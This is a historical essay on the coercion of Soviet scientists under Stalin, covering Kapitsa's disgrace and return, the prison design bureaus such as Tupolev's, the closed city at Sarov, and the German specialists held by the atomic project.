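Accounts of Kapitsa's survival usually rest on one remark by Stalin. When Beria asked for permission to arrest Kapitsa, Stalin is supposed to have answered, "I will remove him for you, but don't you touch him." Holloway quotes these words without giving a source. In Kalinina's *Interview with Pavel Rubinin, July 1992*, Rubinin said that a General Khrulev had been present and had told Kapitsa about it. Andrei Khrulev ran the Red Army's supply services during the war, so he was senior enough to have been in the room.

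The remark therefore passed from Khrulev to Kapitsa and then to Rubinin, who became Kapitsa's assistant only in 1955 and told an interviewer about it more than forty-five years after the event. Holloway's version is probably not independent, since his essay reviews Rubinin's edition of the letters and draws on Rubinin's notes. The remark seems to rest on one second-hand witness, so its exact wording is not reliable. Rubinin added that Stalin considered an arrest impossible because Kapitsa was too well known in the West, but this reason comes from the same single source.

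The gist is more credible than the exact words because it fits what happened. Beria remained one of the most powerful men in the country for seven years after the dismissal, yet his enemy Kapitsa lived in a country house near Moscow the whole time. It is hard to see who but Stalin could have prevented an arrest. Stalin's reasons are less certain. Rubinin himself called Kapitsa's survival a puzzle, and thought Stalin may have liked Kapitsa's openness and enjoyed his letters. In 1950 Malenkov told Kapitsa that Stalin read even the letters Kapitsa wrote to Malenkov. Holloway suggests that Stalin may have wanted to show Beria who was in charge.

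*Piotr Leonidovich Kapitza*, from Trinity College, Cambridge, gives a looser version, in which Stalin took Kapitsa's side and told Beria to get along with the scientists. It also says Kapitsa refused to work with Beria even after Beria gave him a hunting rifle. The first claim is hard to reconcile with a decree that Stalin signed. The gun existed, but it was a double-barrelled shotgun. Kapitsa's son Sergei remembered carrying it on a quail hunt in the autumn of 1946, a few weeks after the dismissal.

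### Life at Nikolina Gora

Kapitsa's Moscow home stood on the institute's grounds, so he lost it along with the directorship. He moved to his dacha, or country house, at Nikolina Gora, west of the city. Reference works, including the encyclopedia entry *Kapitsa (or Kapitza), Petr Leonidovich*, often call what followed house arrest. Holloway uses the more careful phrase "virtual house arrest" when describing what people in the West had heard.

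Neither Holloway nor Kozhevnikov cites an order confining Kapitsa to the house, and he kept several public positions for a while. He remained editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Physics*, the country's English-language physics journal, until it closed in 1947. He held the chair of low-temperature physics at Moscow University until May 1947, when he lost it, supposedly because he held too many offices, though he had fewer by then. That September he took a chair of general physics in the university's new physico-technical department, which he later lost, supposedly because he taught too little.

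Sources differ slightly on when Kapitsa's teaching ended. Holloway dates it to 1949, after he missed the celebration of Stalin's seventieth birthday, while Kozhevnikov gives January 1950 and mentions documents that point to the same absence. The two accounts are easy to reconcile because the birthday fell on 21 December 1949. Kapitsa missed the celebration and lost his chair the following month.

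Rubinin told Kalinina that Kapitsa did not leave his dacha in all those years. This can hardly be literally true, since Kapitsa was a professor in Moscow, but the complaint about his teaching suggests that he seldom went there. Sergei recalled that his father never spent a night in the city. Kapitsa seems to have stayed at home mainly out of fear. In January 1948 the security police murdered the actor Solomon Mikhoels, whom Kapitsa knew, in Minsk, and the authorities presented the death as a road accident. Kapitsa's family feared something similar would happen to him and tried not to let him walk alone.

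Kapitsa's disgrace also hurt other people. Many acquaintances broke off contact, some from fear and some on instructions. The authorities forbade the chemist Nikolai Semenov, a friend since their student days, to see him. An aviation research institute dismissed Kapitsa's son Sergei in 1951, when his dissertation was almost finished, and he had to start again in geophysics.

Kapitsa was ill and despondent for the first six months, then went back to work. He fitted out a laboratory in the watchman's lodge and called it the Hut for Physical Problems, which in Russian has the same initials as his old institute. His sons were his first assistants. He first studied how thin films of liquid flow down a wall, which needed little equipment apart from glass tubes that his son Sergei ground to an accuracy of about a thousandth of a millimetre. At the end of the 1940s he turned to high-power microwave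 generators. Soviet journals printed several of his papers, and Kapitza's *Reports on scientific activities 1946-1955* (1994) covers the period from his dismissal to his return.

Kapitsa could not have kept up his work at the dacha without help from people who officially had nothing to do with him. In September 1946 the physicist Sergei Vavilov, president of the Academy, gave the report on which its presidium dismissed Kapitsa. A year later he privately asked the director of the Institute of Crystallography to take Kapitsa on as a senior research fellow. This carried some risk for Vavilov, whose own loyalty had been questioned at Stalin's meeting with Kurchatov in January 1946. He and Aleksandrov also arranged for the Academy to pay for the work at the dacha, which it recorded as research on an individual plan. The institute lent Kapitsa some equipment and, later, one of its staff.

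"Disgrace", the word Kapitsa's family used, is closer to what happened to him than "house arrest", which is wrong if it means legal confinement. He had lost his posts and most of his friends, and he had good reason to fear for his life, but he could publish and, for more than three years, teach.

### The return, 1953 to 1955

On the day of Beria's arrest in June 1953, two officials came to Kapitsa's dacha, saying they were there to inspect its fire precautions. His son Sergei soon finished showing them the equipment, but they stayed for several more hours without explaining why, until one of them looked at his watch and they left. That evening Sergei saw tanks in the centre of Moscow. He and his father could not work out why the officials had come. The visit may have had nothing to do with Beria, but it shows how exposed they still felt.

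Kapitsa wrote to Malenkov on 22 July, less than a month after Beria's arrest, asking for his former status back. On 28 August the Academy turned his hut into an official institution, the Physical Laboratory of the Academy of Sciences, and his old institute soon rehired him. But he did not get the institute back until January 1955. The new leadership had no quarrel with him like Beria's. A likely reason for the delay of a year and a half is that the institute was still doing atomic work under Aleksandrov, who became Kurchatov's deputy in 1955.

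In 1958 the government formally withdrew the commission's report. The oxygen method had returned to use by then. The decision was partly political, as Kapitsa was running a leading institute and the report had become an embarrassment. But his turbines were also spreading through industry, so an honest review would probably have reached much the same result.

### What his absence cost the bomb

The first Soviet bomb came late, but Kapitsa's departure is unlikely to have caused much of the delay. Stalin approved the timetable half a year after releasing him, so nobody was counting on his help. The best-documented difficulties were in supplying uranium and running the plutonium reactor, which were not his fields. He had been on the project for only four months, mostly as an adviser.

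Kapitsa could still have been useful to the project. The committee had expected him to help with isotope separation, and few people in the country knew as much about running turbines at high speed or getting a factory to build an unfamiliar machine. If his absence slowed anything, it was most likely uranium enrichment. But the first bomb, tested in August 1949, used plutonium, so a delay in enrichment would not have delayed the test.

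Keeping Kapitsa might also have delayed the project. If Stalin had adopted his plan for a single route to the bomb, the project would have had no parallel methods to fall back on. If Stalin had refused, Kapitsa would have gone on quarrelling with Beria. Nobody can say how this would have turned out, but the argument that the state harmed its bomb project by losing him is weak.

The project also gained the use of Kapitsa's institute. Aleksandrov did not want to run it. In his memoirs he says he splashed vodka on his clothes and drank some on the way to Beria's office, hoping to pass for a drunkard. Beria told him he already knew about the vodka and handed him the decree appointing him. Aleksandrov accepted, and on 30 August he divided the institute into four laboratories so that it could take on atomic work.

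He was often away at the project's plants, and from 1948 he was also a deputy head of Laboratory No. 2. In practice, Alexander Shalnikov, the first researcher Kapitsa had hired, ran most of the institute's science. Shalnikov devised a coating to protect plutonium from corrosion, for which the government rewarded him after the 1949 test. He later won a Stalin Prize for methods of extracting and processing tritium, the heavy hydrogen isotope used in thermonuclear weapons. In December 1949 the government ordered the institute to study one of the crystal forms of plutonium, which was code-named "amethyl" in the order. Landau's theorists, also part of the staff Kapitsa had chosen, worked on calculating the bomb's efficiency.

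Other research suffered more, although the institute did not give it up. Shalnikov's colleagues continued to study superconductors and began to use the rare isotope helium-3 at low temperatures. In 1950 Landau and Ginzburg published a theory of superconductivity that physicists still use. Low-temperature physics in Moscow survived Kapitsa's dismissal, and the clearest loss was his own work in the field. He had discovered superfluidity less than ten years before and had spent most of the war working on oxygen, so he had had little time to follow up the discovery.

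The oxygen industry probably lost time too. The government had condemned a method that later became standard, and Kapitsa wrote to Stalin and others that Western firms were developing it from his ideas. Nobody seems to have worked out how much this harmed Soviet steelmaking.

When Kapitsa returned to the institute in 1955, he stopped its atomic work and encouraged its low-temperature research, but did not resume that research himself. According to the Kapitza Institute for Physical Problems' *Pyotr Leonidovich Kapitza*, he continued the work on high-power electronics and plasma he had begun at the dacha. He spent most of his last twenty years trying to heat plasma enough for nuclear fusion, and had not succeeded when he died in 1984. He received the Nobel Prize in 1978 for his work in low-temperature physics, which he had left in 1946.

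## Prison research institutes

Stalin took away Kapitsa's laboratory but did not imprison him. The secret police had imprisoned hundreds of less famous specialists and then given them laboratories to work in. Beria had built up this system before the war, so in 1945 he had a tested way of getting research out of people with every reason to hate him, but he used it for only a small part of the bomb project.

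A prison research institute, or *sharashka* in prisoners' slang, was a laboratory or design bureau that the security police ran and staffed with convicted specialists. Its inmates did the work they had trained for, which few educated prisoners in a labour camp could do. The camp economy, as Khlevnyuk describes it, depended on large projects that needed masses of unskilled workers, so an engineer sent to a camp usually felled trees or dug canals.

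A prison institute also differed from a closed laboratory such as KB-11, where the scientists lived behind a fence but drew salaries and were not serving sentences. David-Fox (2016), in *From Bounded to Juxtapositional*, warns against drawing the distinction too sharply, because under Stalin "free" often meant little more than "not a prisoner". Still, the police could offer to shorten a prisoner's sentence or make him serve the rest of it in a camp, and they could do neither with a free scientist.

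### From Butyrka prison to the Fourth Special Department

The first prison bureaus grew out of a campaign against engineers. In 1928 a Soviet court convicted dozens of mining specialists of sabotage, or "wrecking", and in April 1929 Stalin said that wreckers were present in every branch of industry. By that December a group of convicted aircraft specialists was designing aeroplanes inside Butyrka prison in Moscow, according to a 2020 public lecture by the historian Sergei Shevyrin. A circular of 15 May 1930 spread the practice by telling officials to employ "wreckers" mainly on the premises of the OGPU, as the secret police was then called, and to help them set up experiments. The OGPU convicted 1,152 engineers of wrecking in 1931 alone.

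Shevyrin says that the government meant these prisoners to work only on new weapons, but in practice some did other work. Reznikova's *Sharashki*, an entry in an encyclopedia of St Petersburg, lists a bureau of 1931–32 in which imprisoned architects designed the secret police's Leningrad headquarters and the rebuilding of its garage. In a former convent at Suzdal, about nineteen specialists in plague and tularaemia worked on biological weapons until 1936, when the authorities moved them to an army laboratory on an island.

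In 1938 Beria put the scattered bureaus under a single new department within the NKVD. He renamed it the Special Technical Bureau in 1939 and the Fourth Special Department, its final name, in 1941. Nuriev explains in *Labour equivalent to a feat* (2020), a history of a bureau at an aircraft-engine plant in Kazan, that the NKVD shared control of each bureau with the industrial ministry concerned. The ministry set the task, and the NKVD provided the guards and the head of the bureau. The head was usually an officer with a technical education, but he often understood little of what his prisoners were doing.

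In November 1949 the Interior Ministry ordered new prison bureaus for civilian research, especially in remote regions. But the ministry abolished the Fourth Special Department on 30 March 1953, less than four weeks after Stalin's death, when Beria was again interior minister. He was then handing many police enterprises over to civilian ministries, and the prison bureaus were a small part of these. A few bureaus outlasted Beria. Reznikova lists one outside Leningrad that ran from 1953 to 1955.

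Each bureau was small. Shevyrin takes the figures for the two in Perm from wartime documents. Nuriev's figures for the others are rougher because they come largely from former prisoners' memoirs.

| Bureau | Work | Size |
|---|---|---|
| OKB-172, Leningrad, moved to Perm in the war | Artillery | 150 prisoners |
| Powder bureau, moved from near Moscow to Perm | Propellants | 20 prisoners |
| OKB-16, Kazan | Aircraft and rocket engines | 25–35 specialists in all, with 20–25 free staff |
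| OTB-82, Tushino, near Moscow | Aircraft diesels | 65 specialists |
| Rybinsk bureau | Aircraft engines | About 100 prisoners |
| OTB-40, Kazan | Gunpowder | About 40 prisoners in 1947 |

These six bureaus held roughly 400 people in total, not all at the same time, in a country with around two million prisoners. Other bureaus existed, but a specialist in a camp could not count on a transfer to one.

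### How the incentives worked

The process began with an arrest, usually unrelated to anything the specialist had done. Mikhail Tsirulnikov inspected guns for the army at an artillery factory. In February 1939 a military lawyer reviewed his case and wrote that the charge of wrecking was unproven, and in April another investigator found no documents to support it. The NKVD's special board sentenced him to eight years anyway. His son said the interrogations had left Tsirulnikov blind in one eye. Interrogators broke the wrist and ribs of Lev Kallistov, a colonel in the army's artillery directorate, before his conviction in 1940.

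Many prisoners then went to a camp. Georgy Zhukov, the technical head of an oxygen plant in Perm, was sentenced to ten years after a single interrogation and spent two of them in camps before an artillery bureau took him. Vasily Lapshin, a machining engineer whose brother-in-law was a German citizen, reached Kazan through a camp at Kotlas and two more prisons. When the NKVD set up the Kazan bureau in 1940, it searched the whole camp network for people with the right trades. Time in a camp must have made an offer of bureau work very hard to turn down, though nobody seems to have planned it for that purpose.

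First of all, the bureau offered food. Vasily Yavorsky came to OKB-172 from pushing a wheelbarrow on the railway to Vorkuta, in the Arctic, and recalled that the prison fed him better than a sanatorium. Shevyrin points out that almost any regular meals would have seemed that good to him, but adds that the rations sometimes exceeded the guards' own. Garbin's master's thesis *Il purgatorio del Gulag* (2018), which draws on memoirs, mentions three meals a day with meat, fish and butter, as well as real beds and books. The literary scholar Lev Kopelev, himself a prisoner, also stressed dignity. Lateral's *Science in the Sharashki* quotes him as saying that the staff addressed a prisoner by his name and patronymic, the polite Russian form, after interrogators had taught him that he was "just a nothing".

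Garbin also says that families could visit, but this was not true everywhere. Kallistov's wife and daughter asked about his sentence and were told he had been "exiled without the right of correspondence", which usually meant that the prisoner was dead. They believed it for two years. Then a worker at the plant near Moscow where he was designing guns risked his own life to bring them an album of pressed plants with a note from him.

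The bureaus also isolated prisoners from their free colleagues. In Kazan the free staff were mostly junior technicians, so the convicts held the senior technical jobs. Each free employee signed a pledge to talk with prisoners only about the work, and could not ask a prisoner's surname. OKB-172's prisoners wore civilian clothes and went everywhere under escort, except on the secret proving grounds, which the guards were not allowed to enter. The guards waited outside the fence while the prisoners tested the guns.

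Two further incentives kept people working once they had arrived. Garbin writes that a prisoner could go back to a camp if his project failed and might go free if it succeeded. David Galperin, a chemist at the powder bureau, had helped find a substitute for a scarce ingredient in the propellant of the Katyusha rocket launcher. On 13 August 1943 the state released him, cancelled his conviction and awarded him a decoration. He later became the plant's chief engineer. The Fourth Special Department's own report for 1939–44 records the release of 156 specialists, including Tsirulnikov.

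But release was a favour, and good work did not guarantee it. Dmitry Ustinov, the minister for armaments, had asked for Tsirulnikov by name, while other designers of the same guns stayed in prison. Tsirulnikov still had a conviction on his record and could not go home to Leningrad. In June 1945 the director of the Kazan plant petitioned on behalf of seven engineers who had improved a fighter engine. Nuriev found no reply and assumes, optimistically, that they were freed.

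Prisoners without a patron usually served the full term, and sometimes more. Kallistov finished his ten years in 1947 and, barred from the larger cities, took a job in a factory making sickles. The police arrested him again in 1948 and exiled him to Siberia, and he returned to Moscow only after Stalin's death. E. I. Briskin, once chief engineer of an aircraft-engine plant, completed ten years in camps and prison bureaus and was then exiled indefinitely to Kazakhstan. The hope of release may have motivated everyone in a bureau, but release came mainly to the people whom a minister or factory director wanted to keep.

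### Tupolev and Korolev

The most famous of these institutes, Central Design Bureau No. 29 in Moscow, held much of the Soviet aircraft industry's leadership. The NKVD arrested Andrei Tupolev, the country's best-known aircraft designer, in October 1937 and held him in Butyrka prison. It moved him to a prison bureau in 1938, by Garbin's dating, and soon gathered him and many colleagues at Bureau No. 29. A court did not convict him until 1940, after he had been designing aircraft for the NKVD for more than a year.

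Several teams worked in the bureau. Vladimir Petlyakov led one that had begun designing a high-altitude fighter and in 1940 converted it into a dive bomber, the Pe-2. The authorities released him that year. Soviet factories built more than 11,000 Pe-2s, which probably makes it the most important product of any prison institute. Tupolev's team designed a larger twin-engined bomber, numbered 103, which first flew in January 1941 and later entered service as the Tu-2.

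Tupolev left prison in July 1941, a month after the German invasion, when the government suddenly needed every designer it had. People often describe his release as a reward for the bomber. The timing allows this, but the aircraft was not yet in service. Petlyakov's release a year earlier fits that description better. Neither man had his name cleared on release. Tupolev waited until 1955, after years of designing the country's heavy bombers.

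The NKVD arrested Sergei Korolev, later the head of the Soviet space programme, in 1938 and sent him to Kolyma, the gold-mining region in the far north-east, where he could easily have died. A review of his case led to a lighter sentence and a transfer to the bureau of Tupolev, who had taught him. Korolev remained a prisoner after Tupolev's release and moved to the Kazan bureau, where Valentin Glushko, another prisoner, was developing liquid-fuelled rocket engines. From January 1943 Korolev led a group that fitted one of these engines to a Pe-2 bomber to increase its speed, and the aircraft flew with it that summer.

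A decree of 27 July 1944 released both men early. On 28 August, an accident in a ground test exposed a weakness in the engine's electrical ignition, and later versions exploded in flight more than once. So the state had freed the men before the engine was finished. It decorated both of them in 1945, and they went on working on rockets as free men.

### Output and waste

By official accounts, the system was very productive. An NKVD report that Lateral cites lists twenty weapons projects, twelve of which went into mass production. When officials asked Stalin in July 1947 to decorate OKB-172 and release its best prisoners, they credited the bureau with 23 large projects and more than 60 research studies in ten years. Neither document is neutral. The NKVD had a strong incentive to list its successes, and a count of completed projects leaves out abandoned ones.

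Perm allows a more direct comparison, because a prison bureau and a free one worked there for the same gun factory. Thirteen of the free bureau's designers complained that their bureau had not put a new gun of its own into production since 1940. When the army wanted a 45-millimetre anti-tank gun, both bureaus submitted designs, and the prisoners' gun grouped its shots more tightly. The prisoners also did better on a project to increase the power of a 152-millimetre gun.

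The two groups were not comparable, so this result does not show that imprisonment improved the work. The NKVD had picked its prisoners from the army's artillery directorate and from leading Leningrad institutions, while the free designers all worked at one provincial plant, evidently an unhappy one. To judge the effect of prison, we would need to know what Tsirulnikov could have designed in the same years if he had been free. He became the factory's chief designer after his release, so the authorities cannot have thought that he had to be imprisoned to work well.

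Police control also hindered the work. S. P. Gurenko, the head of the free bureau, went to OKB-172 to propose joint work and spent three hours trying to persuade its deputy head, Samarsky. Tsirulnikov, who was still a prisoner and was the only person there able to judge the technical merits, supported Gurenko at once. Samarsky sent him out of the room and refused the proposal, and an NKVD colonel confirmed the refusal.

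The arrests that came before the prison bureaus opened did the most damage. Aleksei Charomsky had designed an aircraft diesel that rivalled a German engine but had early faults. The factory blamed the design, the design institute blamed the factory, and the police arrested Charomsky and several assistants. The NKVD then decided that bombers urgently needed diesels and made him chief designer of a prison bureau to finish the engine. Part of what that bureau achieved only made up for the arrests. Other losses were permanent. In January 1938 the NKVD shot Ivan Kleimenov, the director of the Reactive Scientific Research Institute in Moscow, and Georgy Langemak, its chief engineer. Korolev and Glushko had both worked at the institute.

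Asif Siddiqi, a historian of Soviet science, has studied the prison institutes as part of the wider treatment of specialists. According to David-Fox's summary of his findings, the police wrongly believed that forced labour was free, and this even led them to arrest people because their professions were useful. For example, they "recruited" geologists for their mines by arresting them. The NKVD arrested Tupolev, by contrast, in a political purge and put him to work afterwards. His case fits better with Khlevnyuk's view that politics outranked economics in 1937 and 1938. Both patterns could be true of different years and professions, and in both, prisoners looked cheap because nobody charged the police for the loss of their previous work.

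Some prisoners died in custody, although the bureaus were far safer than the camps. Nikolai Friede, an artillery specialist, had confessed under beatings. He died in Leningrad's Kresty prison in October 1946, aged about 67, after eight years in custody, and Kallistov was with him.

Research without a clear test was also vulnerable to pressure from administrators. *Medical Research in Stalin's Gulag* (2016), a study of laboratories that the authorities set up inside the camps, finds that camp conditions distorted the science because researchers had to produce work that suited their administrators. An artillery designer faced less of this pressure because the army would find out on the range if his gun scattered its shells, regardless of what the NKVD officer had hoped to report.

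### Refusal inside a prison institute

Hardly anyone in these institutes is known to have refused outright. None of the prisoners whose careers Shevyrin and Nuriev trace did so, and Shevyrin writes that they worked conscientiously. Kallistov later told the KGB that Friede had worked honestly, but he was testifying in 1956, when investigators were reviewing the convictions, and was unlikely to say otherwise. The record is also lopsided, because men who declined a place in a bureau, or kept quiet about their profession in a camp, left no design work for historians to look up.

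The best-known act of resistance in Tupolev's bureau was a technical argument. Leonid Kerber, a radio engineer and fellow prisoner, writes in his memoirs that Beria wanted a four-engined dive bomber. Tupolev thought this unsound and argued for a smaller one with two engines. Beria was angry, but he consulted Stalin and returned with approval for two engines. If Kerber's account is right, Tupolev won, as a prisoner, the sort of argument with Beria that Kapitsa lost as a free man. This may be because Tupolev disputed the aircraft, while Kapitsa disputed Beria's fitness to be in charge.

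The most famous refusal occurs in a novel, Alexander Solzhenitsyn's *In the First Circle*, which draws on his time at Marfino, a prison institute in a former seminary on the edge of Moscow. Solzhenitsyn, a mathematics graduate and artillery officer, was serving eight years for criticising Stalin in letters. He worked at Marfino from 1947, when its prisoners were developing secure telephones, and Kopelev was there with him. In 1950 the authorities sent Solzhenitsyn to a camp at Ekibastuz, in Kazakhstan. In the novel, the mathematician Gleb Nerzhin turns down a comfortable place in a cryptography group and is also sent to the camps.

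Nerzhin's story broadly matches Solzhenitsyn's, so readers tend to treat his decision as Solzhenitsyn's own. The novel cannot establish what Solzhenitsyn's superiors offered him or whether he explicitly refused anything. He may equally have complied reluctantly and been removed because someone noticed how little he did. In either case the penalty was removal, which a prison institute could carry out in a day, without the months of inquiry it took to remove Kapitsa. The other prisoners knew where he had gone, so this was an efficient way to stop refusal from spreading, but it left the institute without a mathematician it needed.

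### Laboratory B and the free designers of the bomb

The atomic project had its own prison institute, Laboratory B. It opened in 1946 beside Lake Sungul in the Urals, under an Interior Ministry directorate headed by Zavenyagin. Its first director, Alexander Uralets, was a colonel in the ministry. Most of its Soviet scientists were political prisoners or exiles, and they worked alongside German specialists, who never numbered more than 26. The total staff grew from 95 in 1946 to 451 in 1955.

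Nikolai Timofeev-Resovsky, who headed the radiobiology division at Sungul, was one of the leading geneticists of his time. He had gone to Berlin in 1925 to help set up a genetics department and stayed there through the war. The NKVD arrested him in September 1945, and he was sentenced to ten years. Zavenyagin wanted him for the atomic project, but Timofeev-Resovsky disappeared into the camps and ended up in one of the worst, near Karaganda in Kazakhstan. Malnutrition permanently damaged his eyesight, and he was half blind when he reached Sungul in 1947, well over a year after his arrest.

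He lived well there. The laboratory gave him a house as good as those planned for the Germans, and his wife and son came from Berlin to join him after she received a letter in his handwriting. Three former colleagues from Berlin headed sections under him. His division studied what radioactive substances do to animals, crops, soil and fresh water.

Sergei Voznesensky, who ran the radiochemistry division at Sungul, came there through the older system of prison institutes. He was arrested in June 1941 and sentenced to ten years, and he led a research group in the Fourth Special Department from 1943 until his transfer to Sungul in December 1947. His chemists worked on cleaning radioactive waste water and on extracting pure isotopes from material that the plutonium plant sent them. This work was useful to the plant and to its workers' health, but nobody at Sungul was designing a bomb.

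That job went to free staff at KB-11 and the Moscow institutes. Beria's reasons have to be inferred, and the simplest is that the people he needed were not in prison. The Fourth Special Department had drawn its staff from people the police had already arrested. By 1945 Kurchatov, Khariton and Zeldovich had been at work for years, and imprisoning them would have broken up functioning teams during the race for the bomb. Imprisonment could also do lasting damage, as Charomsky's diesel and Timofeev-Resovsky's eyesight show.

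The nature of the work probably mattered too, though less than one might think. Prisoners could invent as well as build what they were told to build. Officials reported that no working design comparable to the Kazan rocket engines existed. The bomb differed in how long it took to find out whether an idea was any good. An engine could fail on a test stand within months, but the bomb's designers worked for years before the explosion of August 1949. In the meantime Beria depended on them to criticise one another's calculations, as Tamm's group did when it rejected Zeldovich's thermonuclear design. Samarsky's bureau in Perm, where an officer could send the best engineer out of the room, was poorly suited to that kind of criticism.

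Secrecy is a weaker explanation. A convicted physicist would eventually have finished his sentence knowing how the bomb worked, but the police could then have exiled him, as they did Kallistov and Briskin.

Physicists who were free also had reason to fear prison. Miller and Smith (2015), in *In the shadow of the Gulag*, adapt an economic model in which the fear of losing a job keeps employees working hard. In their Soviet version, the threat of imprisonment replaces the threat of unemployment, so the state can get the same effort from free workers for a lower wage. They have ordinary workers in mind, and the state raised the atomic scientists' pay, but their point about fear applies well to the project. The leading physicists had seen colleagues disappear in 1937 and 1938, and Beria, who now chaired their committee, had put Tupolev to work in prison.

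## Control of movement: travel bans, closed cities and detained Germans

A physicist who feared Beria's prisons would have been safest abroad, but Soviet officials had closed off that option years before the bomb project began. Exit control means any rule or practice that stops a specialist from leaving the country or a project. It does not make anyone work, since a detained scientist can still stay at home or do his job badly, but it gives him more to lose by refusing. A scientist who is already abroad can refuse by staying there and keep his laboratory and salary, whereas one who cannot leave will probably lose his career if he refuses.

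### Kapitsa's detention in 1934

Until 1934 Kapitsa travelled freely between Britain and the Soviet Union. He ran a Cambridge laboratory built around his own machines, but he kept his Soviet passport and went home almost every year from 1926. When Soviet officials offered him posts, he agreed to return without setting a date.

This arrangement looked risky to Moscow after George Gamow, who had developed a quantum theory of nuclear decay, went abroad for a conference in October 1933 and did not return. Kapitsa had advised him to ask only for temporary extensions, so that the authorities would get used to his absence as people do to a "chronic disease". Kapitsa later heard that Gamow had asked Molotov for the same status as Kapitsa as a condition of coming back. Kapitsa gave this as one of three reasons for his own detention. The others were a false report that he was doing war work in England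 and the value of his skills in a future war. Kozhevnikov found no document in which Gamow named Kapitsa, but thinks officials could reasonably have expected a second defection. He also argues that Kapitsa would have had to choose between the two countries within a year or two even without Gamow's defection, because the Soviet Union was cutting its foreign contacts.

*The Return of P. L. Kapitsa to the USSR* (V. E. Fradkin, December 2025) includes five secret reports on Kapitsa that the Leningrad NKVD wrote between 29 September and 1 November 1934. Kapitsa had arrived in Leningrad with his wife Anna on 7 September for a scientific congress. According to the first report, a Kremlin meeting on 16 September decided to keep him in the USSR on the grounds that he informed the English about Soviet science and sold patents to English firms, some of them military. At about that time he was in Kharkiv,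 giving Soviet physicists the drawings of his new machine for liquefying helium.

On 21 September Georgy Pyatakov, a senior industrial official, asked Kapitsa to consider working in the Soviet Union. Kapitsa refused, saying that he was well set up in England and that it was too late. Stalin approved the detention that day. In a telegram that night he wrote that Kapitsa need not be formally arrested, but must be kept from England under the law on non-returners. "This will be something like house arrest," he wrote. "Then we'll see." The 1929 law was an odd choice for Kapitsa, who had just returned, because it allowed the state to shoot officials who refused to come home.

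Valery Mezhlauk, the head of state planning, told Kapitsa the decision on 26 September after a three-and-a-half-hour conversation. Anna could leave and take the car they had brought from England. She went back to their two children in Cambridge, spent a year appealing for his release, and then brought the children to the Soviet Union.

At first Kapitsa refused. He told friends that the state could make him dig canals and could take his body, but nobody would take his spirit, and he threatened to shoot himself. He hoped to slip away on a steamer the next afternoon if there was still no order to hold him. He also expected Rutherford and Einstein to lead a campaign in the Western press, but Rutherford kept the matter quiet while he negotiated, and British newspapers did not report it until April 1935.

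Meanwhile the police followed Kapitsa everywhere. His nephew remembered two men who sat on boxes between the building's outer doors all day and walked close behind Kapitsa whenever he went out. The nephew thought they were meant to wear down Kapitsa's nerves. This is plausible, since they could have tracked his movements without being seen. The NKVD also opened his letters. It spotted a coded sentence from Anna about someone called Roy consulting doctors in London, but admitted it did not know who Roy was.

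Informers did more harm because they came from Kapitsa's own circle. His old friend Semenov wrote to a government official every two days about Kapitsa's state of mind. Semenov told Kapitsa about the letters and was trying to get him a laboratory, but he also told others that he did not trust Kapitsa and feared he would escape. In late October Kapitsa wrote to Semenov that little was left of their friendship and asked him not to visit.

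The police reports are more reliable on what the police did than on what Kapitsa thought. The first one misspelled his name, gave the wrong university and listed a scholar of Buddhism among his supposed sources on defence research. On 27 October Kapitsa told the chemist David Talmud that he would not resume work in the Soviet Union under any conditions. He said nobody could starve him out, because the Royal Society paid him for life wherever he lived. A report from the same day quotes another physicist as saying that Kapitsa had begun talking about working in Kharkiv. Fradkin suspects that some of Kapitsa's behaviour was a performance for the people deciding his case. His conversation with Talmud could easily have been part of that performance, since Talmud had attended the Kremlin meeting in September.

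On 31 October a police officer posing as a city employee brought a letter from Mezhlauk giving Kapitsa three days to propose a research programme. Kapitsa answered that he could not rebuild his Cambridge laboratory without trained assistants, drawings and a helpful industry. He said he would instead study the physics of muscles, in rooms that the physiologist Ivan Pavlov had offered him. This was close to reluctant compliance, since he was offering to work, but on something of little use to Soviet industry. Mezhlauk complained to Stalin that Kapitsa wanted to sabotage the government's decision to keep him in the country for physics, not biology.

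In December Kapitsa agreed to resume his Cambridge research if the government bought his equipment. On 23 December Molotov signed the decree founding the Institute of Physical Problems. Cambridge did not agree to sell the equipment until the autumn of 1935, perhaps partly because Rutherford still hoped to get Kapitsa released. Kapitsa resumed his experiments in the autumn of 1936, after two years without research. He had told Anna that he could not read papers in his own field for fear of going half mad.

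Detention alone got the state very little, because Kapitsa agreed to work only when the government offered him an institute and his own machines. But the offer was attractive largely because he could not leave. He would hardly have chosen an unbuilt institute in Moscow over a working laboratory in Cambridge, but it was much better than no laboratory. After his detention, Soviet physicists could no longer expect to bargain from abroad as Gamow had, and the authorities later kept Landau from travelling too.

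### Closed cities

The bomb project also controlled movement inside the country. The guarded boundary of KB-11 enclosed the whole town of Sarov, which was called Arzamas-16 after a real town some distance to the north. Residents needed a permit to leave, and in the early years they generally got one only for official business. Censors read their post, and residents could not tell relatives where they lived or what they did. Spouses and children could move in, but parents and friends could seldom visit. In return, the shops had much more food than those in most Soviet towns, which mattered a great deal in the hungry years after the war.

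In a closed city, a physicist who wanted to leave his job also needed permission to leave his home, which made conditional withdrawal much harder. Refusal was also less likely to spread, because if a scientist at Sarov stopped cooperating, his neighbours might hear about it but colleagues in Moscow probably would not. Confinement could not make a theorist think harder, so the project still relied on other means for that.

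The laboratory at Obninsk, south-west of Moscow, opened in 1946 under the German physicist Heinz Pose, who had recruited much of the staff in Germany on two-year contracts. At first the Germans could come and go, but in 1948 the authorities put up a fence, and from then on they could leave only with an escort.

Two of Pose's scientists, Karl-Heinrich Riewe and a Dr Renger, declared a "strike". *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000) suggests they hoped that the police would find no other use for them and send them home. They may have been protesting against the fence, or against being kept there after their contracts had run out. If the contracts were the reason, the strike was a conditional withdrawal by people who had fulfilled their side of the agreement. The authorities imprisoned both men as the ringleaders of a sabotage plot. Riewe was sentenced to 25 years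 in the camps and effectively disappeared.

That was far harsher than Kapitsa's treatment in 1934 or 1946. Neither man had Kapitsa's fame or a patron like Stalin, and the laboratory had other Germans who might have copied them.

### How the Germans came, and what they got

In 1945 nearly forty Soviet atomic scientists, some in the uniforms of NKVD colonels, went to Germany to look for uranium, equipment and people. Official Soviet history maintained that all the Germans went to the Soviet Union willingly, under contract. Oleynikov disagrees, and the CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1957) also reports that some volunteered and others were coerced. The three best-known specialists differed greatly in how much choice they had.

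Gustav Hertz came closest to volunteering. He had won a Nobel Prize in physics and separated the isotopes of neon by gas diffusion, a method the Soviet project wanted to use on uranium. In 1944 he, the inventor Manfred von Ardenne and the chemist Peter Thiessen agreed among themselves to go to the Soviet Union after the war. Hertz thought he could not compete with American physicists and did not want their charity.

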